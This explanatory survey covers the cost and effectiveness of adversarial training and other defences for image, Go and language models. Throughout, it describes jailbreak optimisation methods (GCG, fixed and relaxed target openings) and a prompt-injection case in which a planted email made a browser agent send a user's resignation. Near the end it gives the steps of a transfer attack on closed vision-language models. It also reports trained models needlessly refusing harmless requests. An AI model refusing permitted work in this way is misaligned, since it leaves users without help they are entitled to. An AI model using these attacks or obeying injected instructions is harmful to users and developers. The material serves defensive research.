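Adversarial training mainly protects a model against the kind of attack used in training. All the robust accuracies above are for attacks that change each pixel value by no more than a small, fixed amount. An attacker who rotates the image, shifts its colours or covers part of it exceeds that limit. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 image models on six kinds of alteration, including random noise, geometric masks and changes of style. Adversarial fine-tuning,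 which continues training a finished model on adversarial examples, made ResNet-50 models more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour.

In the same tests, a tenfold increase in training data reduced the success rate of the alterations by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Larger models may therefore offer some general protection without adversarial training. But many of these alterations, such as random noise, were not optimised against the model, so resistance to them is weak evidence of resistance to PGD.

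A developer can train against more kinds of attack, but each one adds steps, and an attacker could still use a kind that was left out. Running two ten-step attacks on every image and training on the more damaging result would raise the estimate from 11 to about 21 times the computation of ordinary training.

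## What does adversarial training cost for language models?

Adversarially training a language model with 7 billion parameters takes from under one hour to about 130 hours of GPU time, depending on how the developer finds the attacks. Other drawbacks are often more serious. The model may start refusing harmless requests, and attackers can usually find an attack that the training did not cover.

### Why a full text attack is too slow for training

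Each step of adversarial training needs attacks on the model's current weights. About ten gradient steps are enough to attack an image classifier, but GCG has to run the language model on every candidate suffix it tries. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. With eight new attacks per step, 500 training steps would need 4,000 attacks, or about 1,333 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

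Preparing the attacks in advance would avoid this, but they would then no longer target the model as it changes. Mazeika and colleagues report that an earlier team trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts and got negative results.

### Keeping a pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues' own method, R2D2, keeps 180 attacks and improves them little by little as the model changes. Each training step works as follows:

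1. Draw eight attacks from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower the sum of three losses, L_away + L_toward + L_SFT.

L_away is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model begins its response with the phrase the attacker wants. L_toward is the negative logarithm of the probability of a fixed refusal. L_SFT is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps, the program replaces a fifth of the pool with new attacks to keep the pool varied.

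Each training step runs only five GCG steps per attack, but over 500 training steps each slot in the pool receives about 110 on average. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, which would cost only about $370 even at Runpod's price for the newer H100 ($2.89 an hour).

GCG attacks succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the training. Mazeika and colleagues also found a smaller improvement against attacks less similar to GCG, such as PAIR, which rewrites prompts.

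### Perturbing embeddings

Unlike tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, called embeddings, can change by small amounts, so an attack can use gradients much as PGD does on images. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replace each embedding E(vᵢ) with

E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

and use ten gradient steps to find the δᵢ that make a harmful answer most likely. The developer then trains the model to refuse anyway. No typed text corresponds exactly to the altered embeddings, but this doesn't matter during training.

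One such attack takes 20 passes through the model (ten forward and ten backward), compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods on it. To keep the model useful, CAT mixes in ordinary conversations, while CAPO instead uses a loss that discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

Xhonneux and colleagues' headline figure is that R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as CAPO. This assumes 2,000 R2D2 training steps, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 steps, R2D2 takes about 75 times as much computation as CAPO and 177 times as much as CAT. The timings also suggest that 500 is right. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per R2D2 step on one A100, so 500 steps would take 218 GPU-hours and 2,000 would take 871. The reported run took 128 GPU-hours, which is closer to the 500-step estimate.

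The saving is large in any case. At the measured 3.2 seconds per step, CAT's 780 steps take 42 minutes on one A100, or about $2 at the same H100 price. Part of the difference comes from CAT's smaller batches and from updating only a small set of added weights, not from the attack. A single run is also a small part of the total compute, since Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours altogether.

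The table shows their results for 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. "Answered" is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, and MT-Bench is a test of conversational ability scored out of ten.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
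| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. With 40 requests, a difference of five percentage points is only two requests. For PAIR against R2D2, the paper gives 60% in its table but 40% in its text. It also labels the third row CAPO, although the text and the listed settings indicate that the model is CAT.

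All the methods greatly reduced GCG's success rate, but protection against PAIR varied. On Phi-3-mini, CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged, while CAPO reduced it to zero. The gains come from the attacks used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Google's small Gemma model with CAPO but without these attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points.

### Needless refusals

The R2D2 model refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests, including a request for a story. Xhonneux and colleagues had written these requests as commands, in the same style as the harmful ones in HarmBench, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that style. It answered the request for a story when they rephrased it as a polite question. Polite wording also drew harmful answers to 12.5% of harmful requests, although GCG had failed on all 40 of them.

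Standard tests can miss this problem because they often leave out the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. With that formatting included, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions (5.4%). Zephyr with CAT refused 217 (3.8%), so its near-perfect score on the 40 harmless requests makes it look better than it is. Phi-3-mini with CAPO refused only two, and Zephyr without adversarial training refused none.

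Adversarial training also made answers worse. Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell by about one and a half points with R2D2 and slightly more with CAT. Mazeika and colleagues reported a loss of only half a point for R2D2, but they compared the R2D2 model with a version of Mistral that scored 6.5, well below Zephyr's 7.28.

### Perturbing activations, and later methods

The attack can also act further inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns the text into internal activations, and the second, g, turns those into an answer. The training minimises

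Σᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where PGD finds the δᵢ within a limit on its Euclidean length. In the targeted version, the developer supplies a harmless and a harmful answer to each prompt, and the attack pushes the model towards the harmful one. The idea is that many different prompts may lead to similar activations, so one perturbation can stand in for attacks that nobody has written yet.

Each attack should take about as much computation as an embedding attack, and can take less. Once the program has computed f(xᵢ), it only has to rerun g, which halves the computation if the perturbation enters halfway through the network.

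Later work keeps these attacks, which take little computation, and tries to improve the protection they give. *MixAT* (2025) adds some attacks in actual text to the embedding attacks. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO. The same paper cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on short suffixes also protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length. If this holds generally, a developer can save computation by training on short attacks.

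*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why training on altered embeddings should protect against attacks typed as text. For linear transformers, which are much simpler than commercial models, it proves a bound on the harm from text attacks that shrinks as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. It also tests a resulting training method on six real models against six attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to further reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. It also reports that searching for attacks in text takes a lot of computation, so that problem was still open in mid-2026.

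### Who pays more as both sides spend?

A single training run is little evidence of what happens when attackers respond with more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured the floating-point operations used for attacks and for adversarial training as a share of those used to pretrain the model. Most of the tests used language models turned into classifiers, for example to recognise spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

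Model size alone was an unreliable defence. In judging film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But in detecting spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and robustness within six families of chat models. Ehghaghi and colleagues consider their 2026 results consistent with those of Howe and colleagues.

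Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 new GCG attacks to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or rose, unlike the accuracy of image classifiers.

To find out who gains when both sides spend more, they asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie close to a straight line, which means that

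C_attack ∝ C_defence^s

where s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling the training would force the attacker to double their computation too. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a developer who doubles the training raises the attacker's costs by only about 41%. The slope was lower still when the attacker used a kind of attack that the training had not covered.

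This doesn't mean that the defender uses more computation overall, because C_defence is the computation for the whole training and C_attack is the computation for attacking one text. In one spam experiment, Howe and colleagues used 0.001% of the pretraining computation for adversarial training. An attack that used a tenth as much computation as the adversarial training succeeded half the time before it and less than 10% of the time afterwards. An attacker who moves on to another text after each failure would therefore need an average of two attacks per success before the training and more than ten after it, and ten attacks take as much computation as the whole training.

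The cost is low in either case. For the 11.6-billion-parameter Pythia model, adversarial training takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. An L40S running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in about an hour and a half, for roughly $2.50. Each attack would cost about 25 cents.

Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage. They needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation. They were also more robust to small changes in the attack. After training on strings at the end of the text, larger models were fairly robust to strings inserted near the end, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested. They also note that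 attacks inside the model that take less computation could make the training more efficient and change the slope of the trend.

### A Go program that kept losing

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, has been through several rounds of attack and defence. The attacker trains an opposing program to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The original opponent beat KataGo in 97% of games, but it played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger human players recognise easily.

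In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) trained new opponents against the improved versions, and also made their own hardened version by alternating between attack and defence for nine rounds. Their opponents could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights.

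The table gives the computation used to train each opponent as a share of the total used to train the version it attacked. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and is already superhuman at 64 positions.

| Version attacked | Positions per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Official, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
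| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds, different opponent | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

With enough search, the version from each round beat the latest opponent used in its training in more than 95% of games. The defences also made new attacks harder. The opponent in the third row won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But each defended version still often lost to at least one new opponent, and most of the successful attacks again involved rings of stones.

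The shares in the table can mislead in both directions. Most of KataGo's training taught it to play Go, so the hardening alone took much less compute than the total. But the attackers often reused earlier work. The opponent that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of those went into the older opponent it started from. The update took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo. At the $1.55 an hour assumed earlier for the same type of GPU, the update would cost about $11,000 and KataGo's training about $1.5 million.

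In iterated training, the defender also has to generate attacks. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. More efficient ways to generate attacks would therefore help the defender more than more efficient training would. Go should be an easy case for defence, since the rules limit every move and KataGo plays far better than any person. A chatbot has to handle many more kinds of input, but we can't infer the slope or the computation required for language models from results in Go.

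### What developers say they do

Commercial developers now use adversarial training to make models ignore hidden instructions (prompt injection). Google DeepMind describes its approach in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The team tested other defences against fixed attacks, then against attacks adapted to each defence. It also fine-tuned Gemini on adversarial examples, tested Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks and tried combining the training with other defences. The adaptive attacks make this stronger evidence than a general statement that a product is secure, although Google ran the tests on its own model.

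OpenAI's Atlas browser has an agent that reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company searches for weaknesses in the agent with an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning. When the attacker finds a new technique, OpenAI trains the agent against it. In statements quoted by ITPro, the company says it does this continuously and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed.

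In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI trained its latest update directly on such attacks, and quotes the company as saying prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

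These statements describe OpenAI's process, and the demonstration shows that the undefended agent was vulnerable, but neither shows how often attacks succeed after the training or what the training costs. The process resembles Tseng and colleagues' alternating rounds, so its running costs probably depend mainly on the search for new attacks. A developer that keeps releasing new models has to continue that search for as long as it sells the product.

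### The price of separate classifiers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. These classifiers add computation to every request. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reports that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, even after it reduced the overhead by building them from a smaller model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, on 5,000 conversations from its Claude.ai service.

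*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computation. A very simple classifier monitors every exchange by reading the main model's internal activations, and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. The paper gives its overhead as 3.5% relative to the previous generation of classifiers, while the 23.7% figure is relative to the main model, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the 3.5% means that the new classifiers need 3.5% as much computation as the old ones, which added 23.7%, the new overhead is below 1% of the main model's computation.

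On a busy service, even a small overhead from classifiers soon exceeds the computation used for adversarial training. Suppose a company runs a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 GPUs. The classifiers would use the equivalent of R2D2's 128 GPU-hours in about five and a half hours at an overhead of 23.7%, or in a little over five days at 1%. Adversarial training adds no computation per request, but the developer has to repeat it for each new model and whenever a new attack succeeds.

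As far as the published figures can be compared, classifiers refuse fewer harmless requests than adversarially trained models do. At the classifiers' rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would needlessly refuse 500 of them. At the 5.4% rate at which the R2D2 model refused exam questions, it would refuse 54,000. However, the two rates come from different tests, one on ordinary requests and the other on exam questions, and R2D2 is a research method from early 2024. Adversarial training can also keep needless refusals low, as CAPO's two refusals in 5,700 show.

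Anthropic's testers found about one serious weakness per 198,000 attempts against the newer system. The developer measured this rate in its own tests, and it counts attempts by people looking for weaknesses, so it can't be compared with GCG's success rates on 40 requests. Classifiers are also vulnerable to the attacks that Howe and colleagues studied, and they may need adversarial training themselves. A developer who uses both methods has to do the training, run extra computation on every request and accept the needless refusals that each method causes.

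## Which laboratory assumptions hold outside the laboratory?

Laboratory attacks usually assume more access than outsiders have to deployed systems. Few companies expose their models' weights, many allow few or no queries, and an attacker may never see the model's output. But each kind of access is available for some products, and an attacker can choose which product to attack.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems, while 80% used benchmarks. Image data was used in 63% of the papers, and data on malware, phishing or intrusion detection in only 5%. The review predates today's chatbots and leaves out machine learning conferences.

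In 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems whether outsiders could access their training data, model, inputs and outputs (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). The largest group, 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave them no access.

The survey left out people who only use products such as ChatGPT, so it mainly describes models that companies build or adapt themselves. Most respondents worked for companies in Europe or North America. A quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the four questions, and the percentages below are shares of all 271.

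Respondents' data also differed from the usual test images. More than half worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, far fewer than a photograph has. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implies that an attacker gains less from tiny changes when an input has fewer values.

### Access to the weights

A white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, can compute gradients and check each step before using the result. Accordingly, Mądry and colleagues' network made more mistakes under white-box attacks than under transferred ones.

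In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 7.7% of respondents said that their model was public, and 75.5% said that outsiders could not access it. A white-box attacker needs both a public model and a way to submit the altered input. Both conditions held for 4.1% of respondents, while a black-box attack was possible for 34.6%.

The 4.1% is probably too low for software that runs on users' own devices. A 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. A developer may regard such a model as private even though anyone with the app can extract it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only the routes that practitioners know about.

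### Knowledge of the training data

In most transfer experiments, the surrogate learns from the same images and classes as the hidden model. Researchers may still call such an attack "black-box". Apruzzese and colleagues found that the black-box attacker had no similar data in one paper, models already trained for the same task in another, and the victim's exact training set in a third.

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) question whether an attacker would know a company's training data but nothing about its model. Their example is a hospital system that estimates pain from patients' faces. Someone who wants drugs can't query the system and may not know which kinds of pain it distinguishes, but could collect photographs and train a surrogate model on them.

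To imitate this, they divided standard image collections between a surrogate and a victim with the same architecture, varying how many classes and images the two shared. They attacked the surrogate with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, gave the altered images to the victim and measured

success = victim's accuracy before the attack − its accuracy afterwards

Raff and colleagues summarise the result as a success rate of at most 33%, compared with 100% for a white-box attack. This comparison exaggerates the effect of missing data. Success is measured as lost accuracy, so a victim that starts at 60% can lose at most 60 points. The attacker also lacks the victim's weights, which would lower success even with identical data. In one Mini-ImageNet setting, success was 35%, slightly above the stated maximum. However, the attacks used ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the common 8/255, and less visible changes would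 probably have reduced accuracy less.

Attack success did not depend consistently on how much the two models overlapped. The table shows the correlation of success with the share of classes and the share of images that the models had in common. A value near 1 means success rose steadily with overlap.

| Image collection | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
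| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-100, attacks worked better on average when the models shared fewer classes, but results also varied more from run to run. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern. The variation matters when a failed attack would alert the defender, because the attacker then gets only one attempt.

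They therefore built a version of PGD that hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and averages over 100 such selections at each step. This made success almost independent of the number of shared classes, so an attacker could estimate a minimum success rate in advance. With 250 steps, the attack computes 25,000 gradients per image, 625 times as many as a 40-step attack, but it still costs less than one cent per image for a ResNet-50 at the L40S price used earlier.

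The mismatch also hurt defenders. When both models had undergone adversarial training, the victim was in some cases up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than without adversarial training. The drop was largest when the two models shared few classes. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to attacks built on the defender's own classes.

An attacker who tests only on a surrogate may not notice that an attack will fail. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) measured this in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They ran 100 attacks per setting, each aimed at a chosen wrong class.

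| What the attacker lacked | Success on the attacker's copy | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| The edges of the images, in two settings | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
| The architecture (copy had fewer layers) | 99% | 10% |
| The architecture (copy had narrower layers) | 82% | 20% |
| Some training images (copy used 35,000 of 50,000) | 93% | 18% |

The copy with fewer layers was the easiest to fool, but only a tenth of those attacks worked on the victim model. These are old results for one attack on a simple task, and making a model predict a chosen wrong class is difficult.

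Later work on image classifiers found more reasons why results on a surrogate can be misleading. According to *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), attacks can transfer less well when the attacker has to create the surrogate's training data, or when that data has a different balance of classes from the victim's. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports noticeable differences even between two surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights.

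### Unlimited queries

With more queries, an attacker can estimate gradients better, try more random changes and discard the failures. Grosse and colleagues compared the query limits practitioners reported with the minimum numbers of queries needed by 11 black-box attacks from an earlier review.

| Queries an outsider may send | Share of respondents | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
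| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few respondents set their query limit in that range. Reducing an attack from 900 queries to 200 would therefore make few more systems vulnerable, while reducing it from 200 to 50 would make many more vulnerable.

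According to the table, between 17% and 24% of respondents' systems allow the median of 1,752 queries that HopSkipJump needs. Square Attack's average of 31 queries on VGG-16 could fit within many of the tightest limits, but its average of 197 on Inception v3 could not. A company can change its limit at any time, and Grosse and colleagues argue that a security assessment should not depend on a setting so easy to change.

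### A visible answer

A black-box attacker must be able to send inputs to the system and see its outputs to learn from them. The more detailed the outputs are, the fewer queries the attacker needs.

Of Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 49.1% made outputs freely available and 37% kept them hidden. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could send inputs but had no access to the outputs, the model or the training data. An attacker can submit an adversarial example to such a system, but has to build it using a surrogate model and may never find out whether it worked.

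Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users can't directly observe its decisions. A network monitor, for example, may send its alarm to an administrator, who blocks the suspicious computer hours later or does nothing. The attacker can't tell which of many earlier actions caused a block, or whether the model had anything to do with it.

Commercial chatbots exist to answer users, so they show the text of each answer, but not necessarily the probabilities the model assigned to the words.

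### A model with nothing around it

When researchers test a model alone, getting a wrong answer from it counts as a complete success. A deployed product may have several other defences. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook handled spam such as a pornographic image with a link. An attacker had to get past four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, and stops anyone who sends many requests in a short time.
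2. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen, or got its permission to post in some other illegitimate way.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting very fast or contacting unusual groups of people.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a nudity classifier.

Most research on evading such systems attacks only the application layer. At Facebook, that layer mainly handled violations by real people, because the earlier layers were supposed to have removed most large-scale abuse.

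A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer responded. If the access layer has flagged the account, a better image will not help. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower activity limit. A separate component then determines whether the system bans the user, removes the post, shows a CAPTCHA or waits. The same image can therefore get different responses at different times.

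This damages the attacks that learn from labels. HopSkipJump, for example, estimates its direction from the labels of many shifted copies of an image. Suppose that a share q of the responses has nothing to do with the image. The useful signal shrinks to 1 − q of its former size while the random error stays about the same, so the attacker needs roughly

1 / (1 − q)²

times as many copies for an equally good estimate. If half the responses come from other layers, that means four times as many copies, and if 90% do, a hundred times as many. Binary search suffers even more, since one misleading response can make it discard the half that contains the boundary.

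Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how often spam gets through all four layers, and they warn that a complex system can still be easy to evade. Extra components can even give the attacker more to exploit. They cite an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the step that resizes an image before the model receives it. Resizing turns the attacker's image into a different picture, which the model labels correctly, so a test of the model alone would miss the attack.

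### Targets fixed in advance

Before optimising an attack, a developer has to define success in a form that a program can measure. An untargeted attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, which could be any of 999 in a 1,000-class problem, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one wrong class the attacker chose. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, so a given set of altered images can never score higher on the targeted measure.

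The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks is especially large for transfer. Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely kept their chosen label on another model, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). *CAAD 2018* (2018) reports that none of the targeted attacks in a 2017 contest transferred, and that contestants instead concentrated on classifiers they expected the organisers to use. Untargeted examples probably transfer more easily because many changes push an image away from its correct class in several models at once, while the direction towards one particular class differs more between models.

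Whether a fixed target makes an attack harder than necessary depends on what the attacker wants. It makes no difference to a spammer facing a filter that can only answer "allow" or "block", because there is only one wrong answer. Someone who wants to avoid face recognition only needs the system to find no match, so optimising the photograph to resemble one other person would make the task harder for no benefit, although an impostor would need that resemblance. The criterion for an untargeted attack can also be too lenient, because it counts many wrong labels that are of no use to the attacker.

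For language models, GCG searches for a prompt that makes every token of a fixed opening to the answer likely, even if the model would naturally comply in other words. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how far this opening can be from a real answer. When the model answered harmless requests in its own words, its average loss per token was between 0.04 and 0.24, or token probabilities of about 96% to 79%. GCG's loss on the fixed opening stayed well above this range even after the attack had worked and the exact wording was no longer needed.

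Yang and colleagues then relaxed the target opening. They optimised each attack on 20 HarmBench requests, tested it on 200, and repeated every experiment three times. The table compares the fixed and relaxed openings, with transfer averaged over seven other models.

| Model used to build the attack | Success on that model | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5% → 85.2% | 18.4% → 50.3% |
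| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% → 77.8% | 20.5% → 49.9% |

Part of this gain came from attacks working better on the model used to build them. For attacks built on Llama 3, the average success rate on other models was 58% of the rate on Llama 3 before the change and 59% afterwards, so transfer rose only in proportion. For attacks built on Llama 2, this ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which suggests that relaxing the target also made the attacks less specific to one model.

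With Llama 3, the style of the opening mattered most. Relaxing only the style requirement raised average transfer to 44.8%. Ignoring small deviations towards the end of the opening gave 14.1% by itself, which is below the original result. Transfer also varied widely between models. The relaxed attack from Llama 3 succeeded on 88.2% of requests to Vicuna but only 10.7% to Google's Gemma. On a 2023 version of GPT-4, it raised success only from 5.8% to 13.5%.

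Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, still used fixed openings but chose ones that the attacked model was more likely to produce. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%, on a measure they call nuanced attack success. The attack was white-box and did not test transfer, but it shows that a low GCG score can result from a badly chosen target rather than a robust model.

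A fixed opening can also make an attack look more successful than it is. According to *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), models often repeat the generic opening and then refuse. A test that checks only for the opening would count these refusals as successes. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the usual target often led to incomplete or unrealistic answers. The success rate measured with a fixed opening can therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to interpret unless someone also judges the full answers.

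### The case for testing the worst case

Researchers have good reasons to assume a stronger attacker than most companies will meet. Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows how it works. In machine learning, a white-box attacker can submit any input that a black-box attacker can, so a model that resists every change within the perturbation budget resists both. If a white-box attack fails, the model may still be vulnerable to changes the search missed, but the failure is better evidence of resistance than a failed black-box attack.

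Secrecy can also end suddenly. Raff and colleagues describe a face recognition company that publicly exposed its code and training data through a misconfigured web service. They consider white-box attacks impractical in most cases, but recommend robust models where data has already been stolen or where a motivated attacker can take the software apart, as with the antivirus product Cylance.

The models in many products are also less secret than their owners might think. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker has a surrogate that shares most of its training with the hidden model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the internal activations of a pretrained language model help predict which attacks will still work after fine-tuning, so an attacker can search the public model for attacks that are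 likely to transfer. Raff and colleagues point out that companies commonly build image classifiers from networks trained on ImageNet, so outsiders can easily guess some of the details.

Companies may restrict access for commercial or technical reasons rather than as a deliberate defence. Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the access their systems gave. A company that restricts access for other reasons could remove the restrictions for a new product without considering the effect on attacks.

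Richards and colleagues' results were erratic, which is another reason not to rely on an attacker's ignorance. A defender who finds that attacks built on one surrogate model transfer poorly can't conclude that attacks built on another will too. Secrecy does not necessarily protect language models either, since Nasr and colleagues' search program usually beat the MELON defence without any information about how it worked.

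Raff and colleagues object that someone with enough access for a white-box attack often has an easier way to do harm. A person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could probably alter the medical record instead. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is appropriate for researchers to assume perfect knowledge, but reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first. A company needs a worst-case test to learn how much damage a leak could do, and a test with realistic access to judge how likely an attack is today. The worst-case test must also include the components around the model, since even a perfectly robust classifier would not have stopped the attack on image resizing.

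## Do attacks built on open models work on commercial AI models?

Attacks built on open models often make commercial AI models describe the wrong picture. In three sets of tests from 2026, the newest of these attacks succeeded on between 44.5% and 92.5% of image pairs, depending on the model and the attack. Those rates use a fairly lenient definition of success and fall steeply under a strict one. Images meant to make a model break its safety rules have rarely worked on models other than the ones used to build them.

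### How the attack works

A chatbot that accepts pictures is a vision-language model. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, and a language model reads the features and the user's question. Companies keep their encoders secret, but several open ones exist. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. An attacker makes an image that produces misleading features in several open encoders and hopes it will do the same in the secret one.

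The attack has five steps:

1. Choose a source image, which people will see, and a target image, which the model should describe.
2. Run both through several open encoders and compare their features.
3. Change the pixels of the source slightly, within the perturbation budget, to bring its features closer to those of the target.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, each time with a different crop, resolution or brightness.
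5. Send the result to the hidden model with an ordinary question, such as a request to describe the image.

The second and third steps amount to solving

minimise over δ: Σₘ wₘ · [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_t))], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here x is the source image, x_t the target image, fₘ the features from encoder m and wₘ the weight of that encoder. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the sum shrinks as the altered source's features become more like the target's. This attack uses the same idea as Sabour and colleagues' attack with a guide image, but it matches features in several encoders at once.

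That agreement accounts for much of the success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks built on three versions of CLIP succeeded on an average of 60% of 100 image pairs across three commercial models. With one version, the average fell to 14%.

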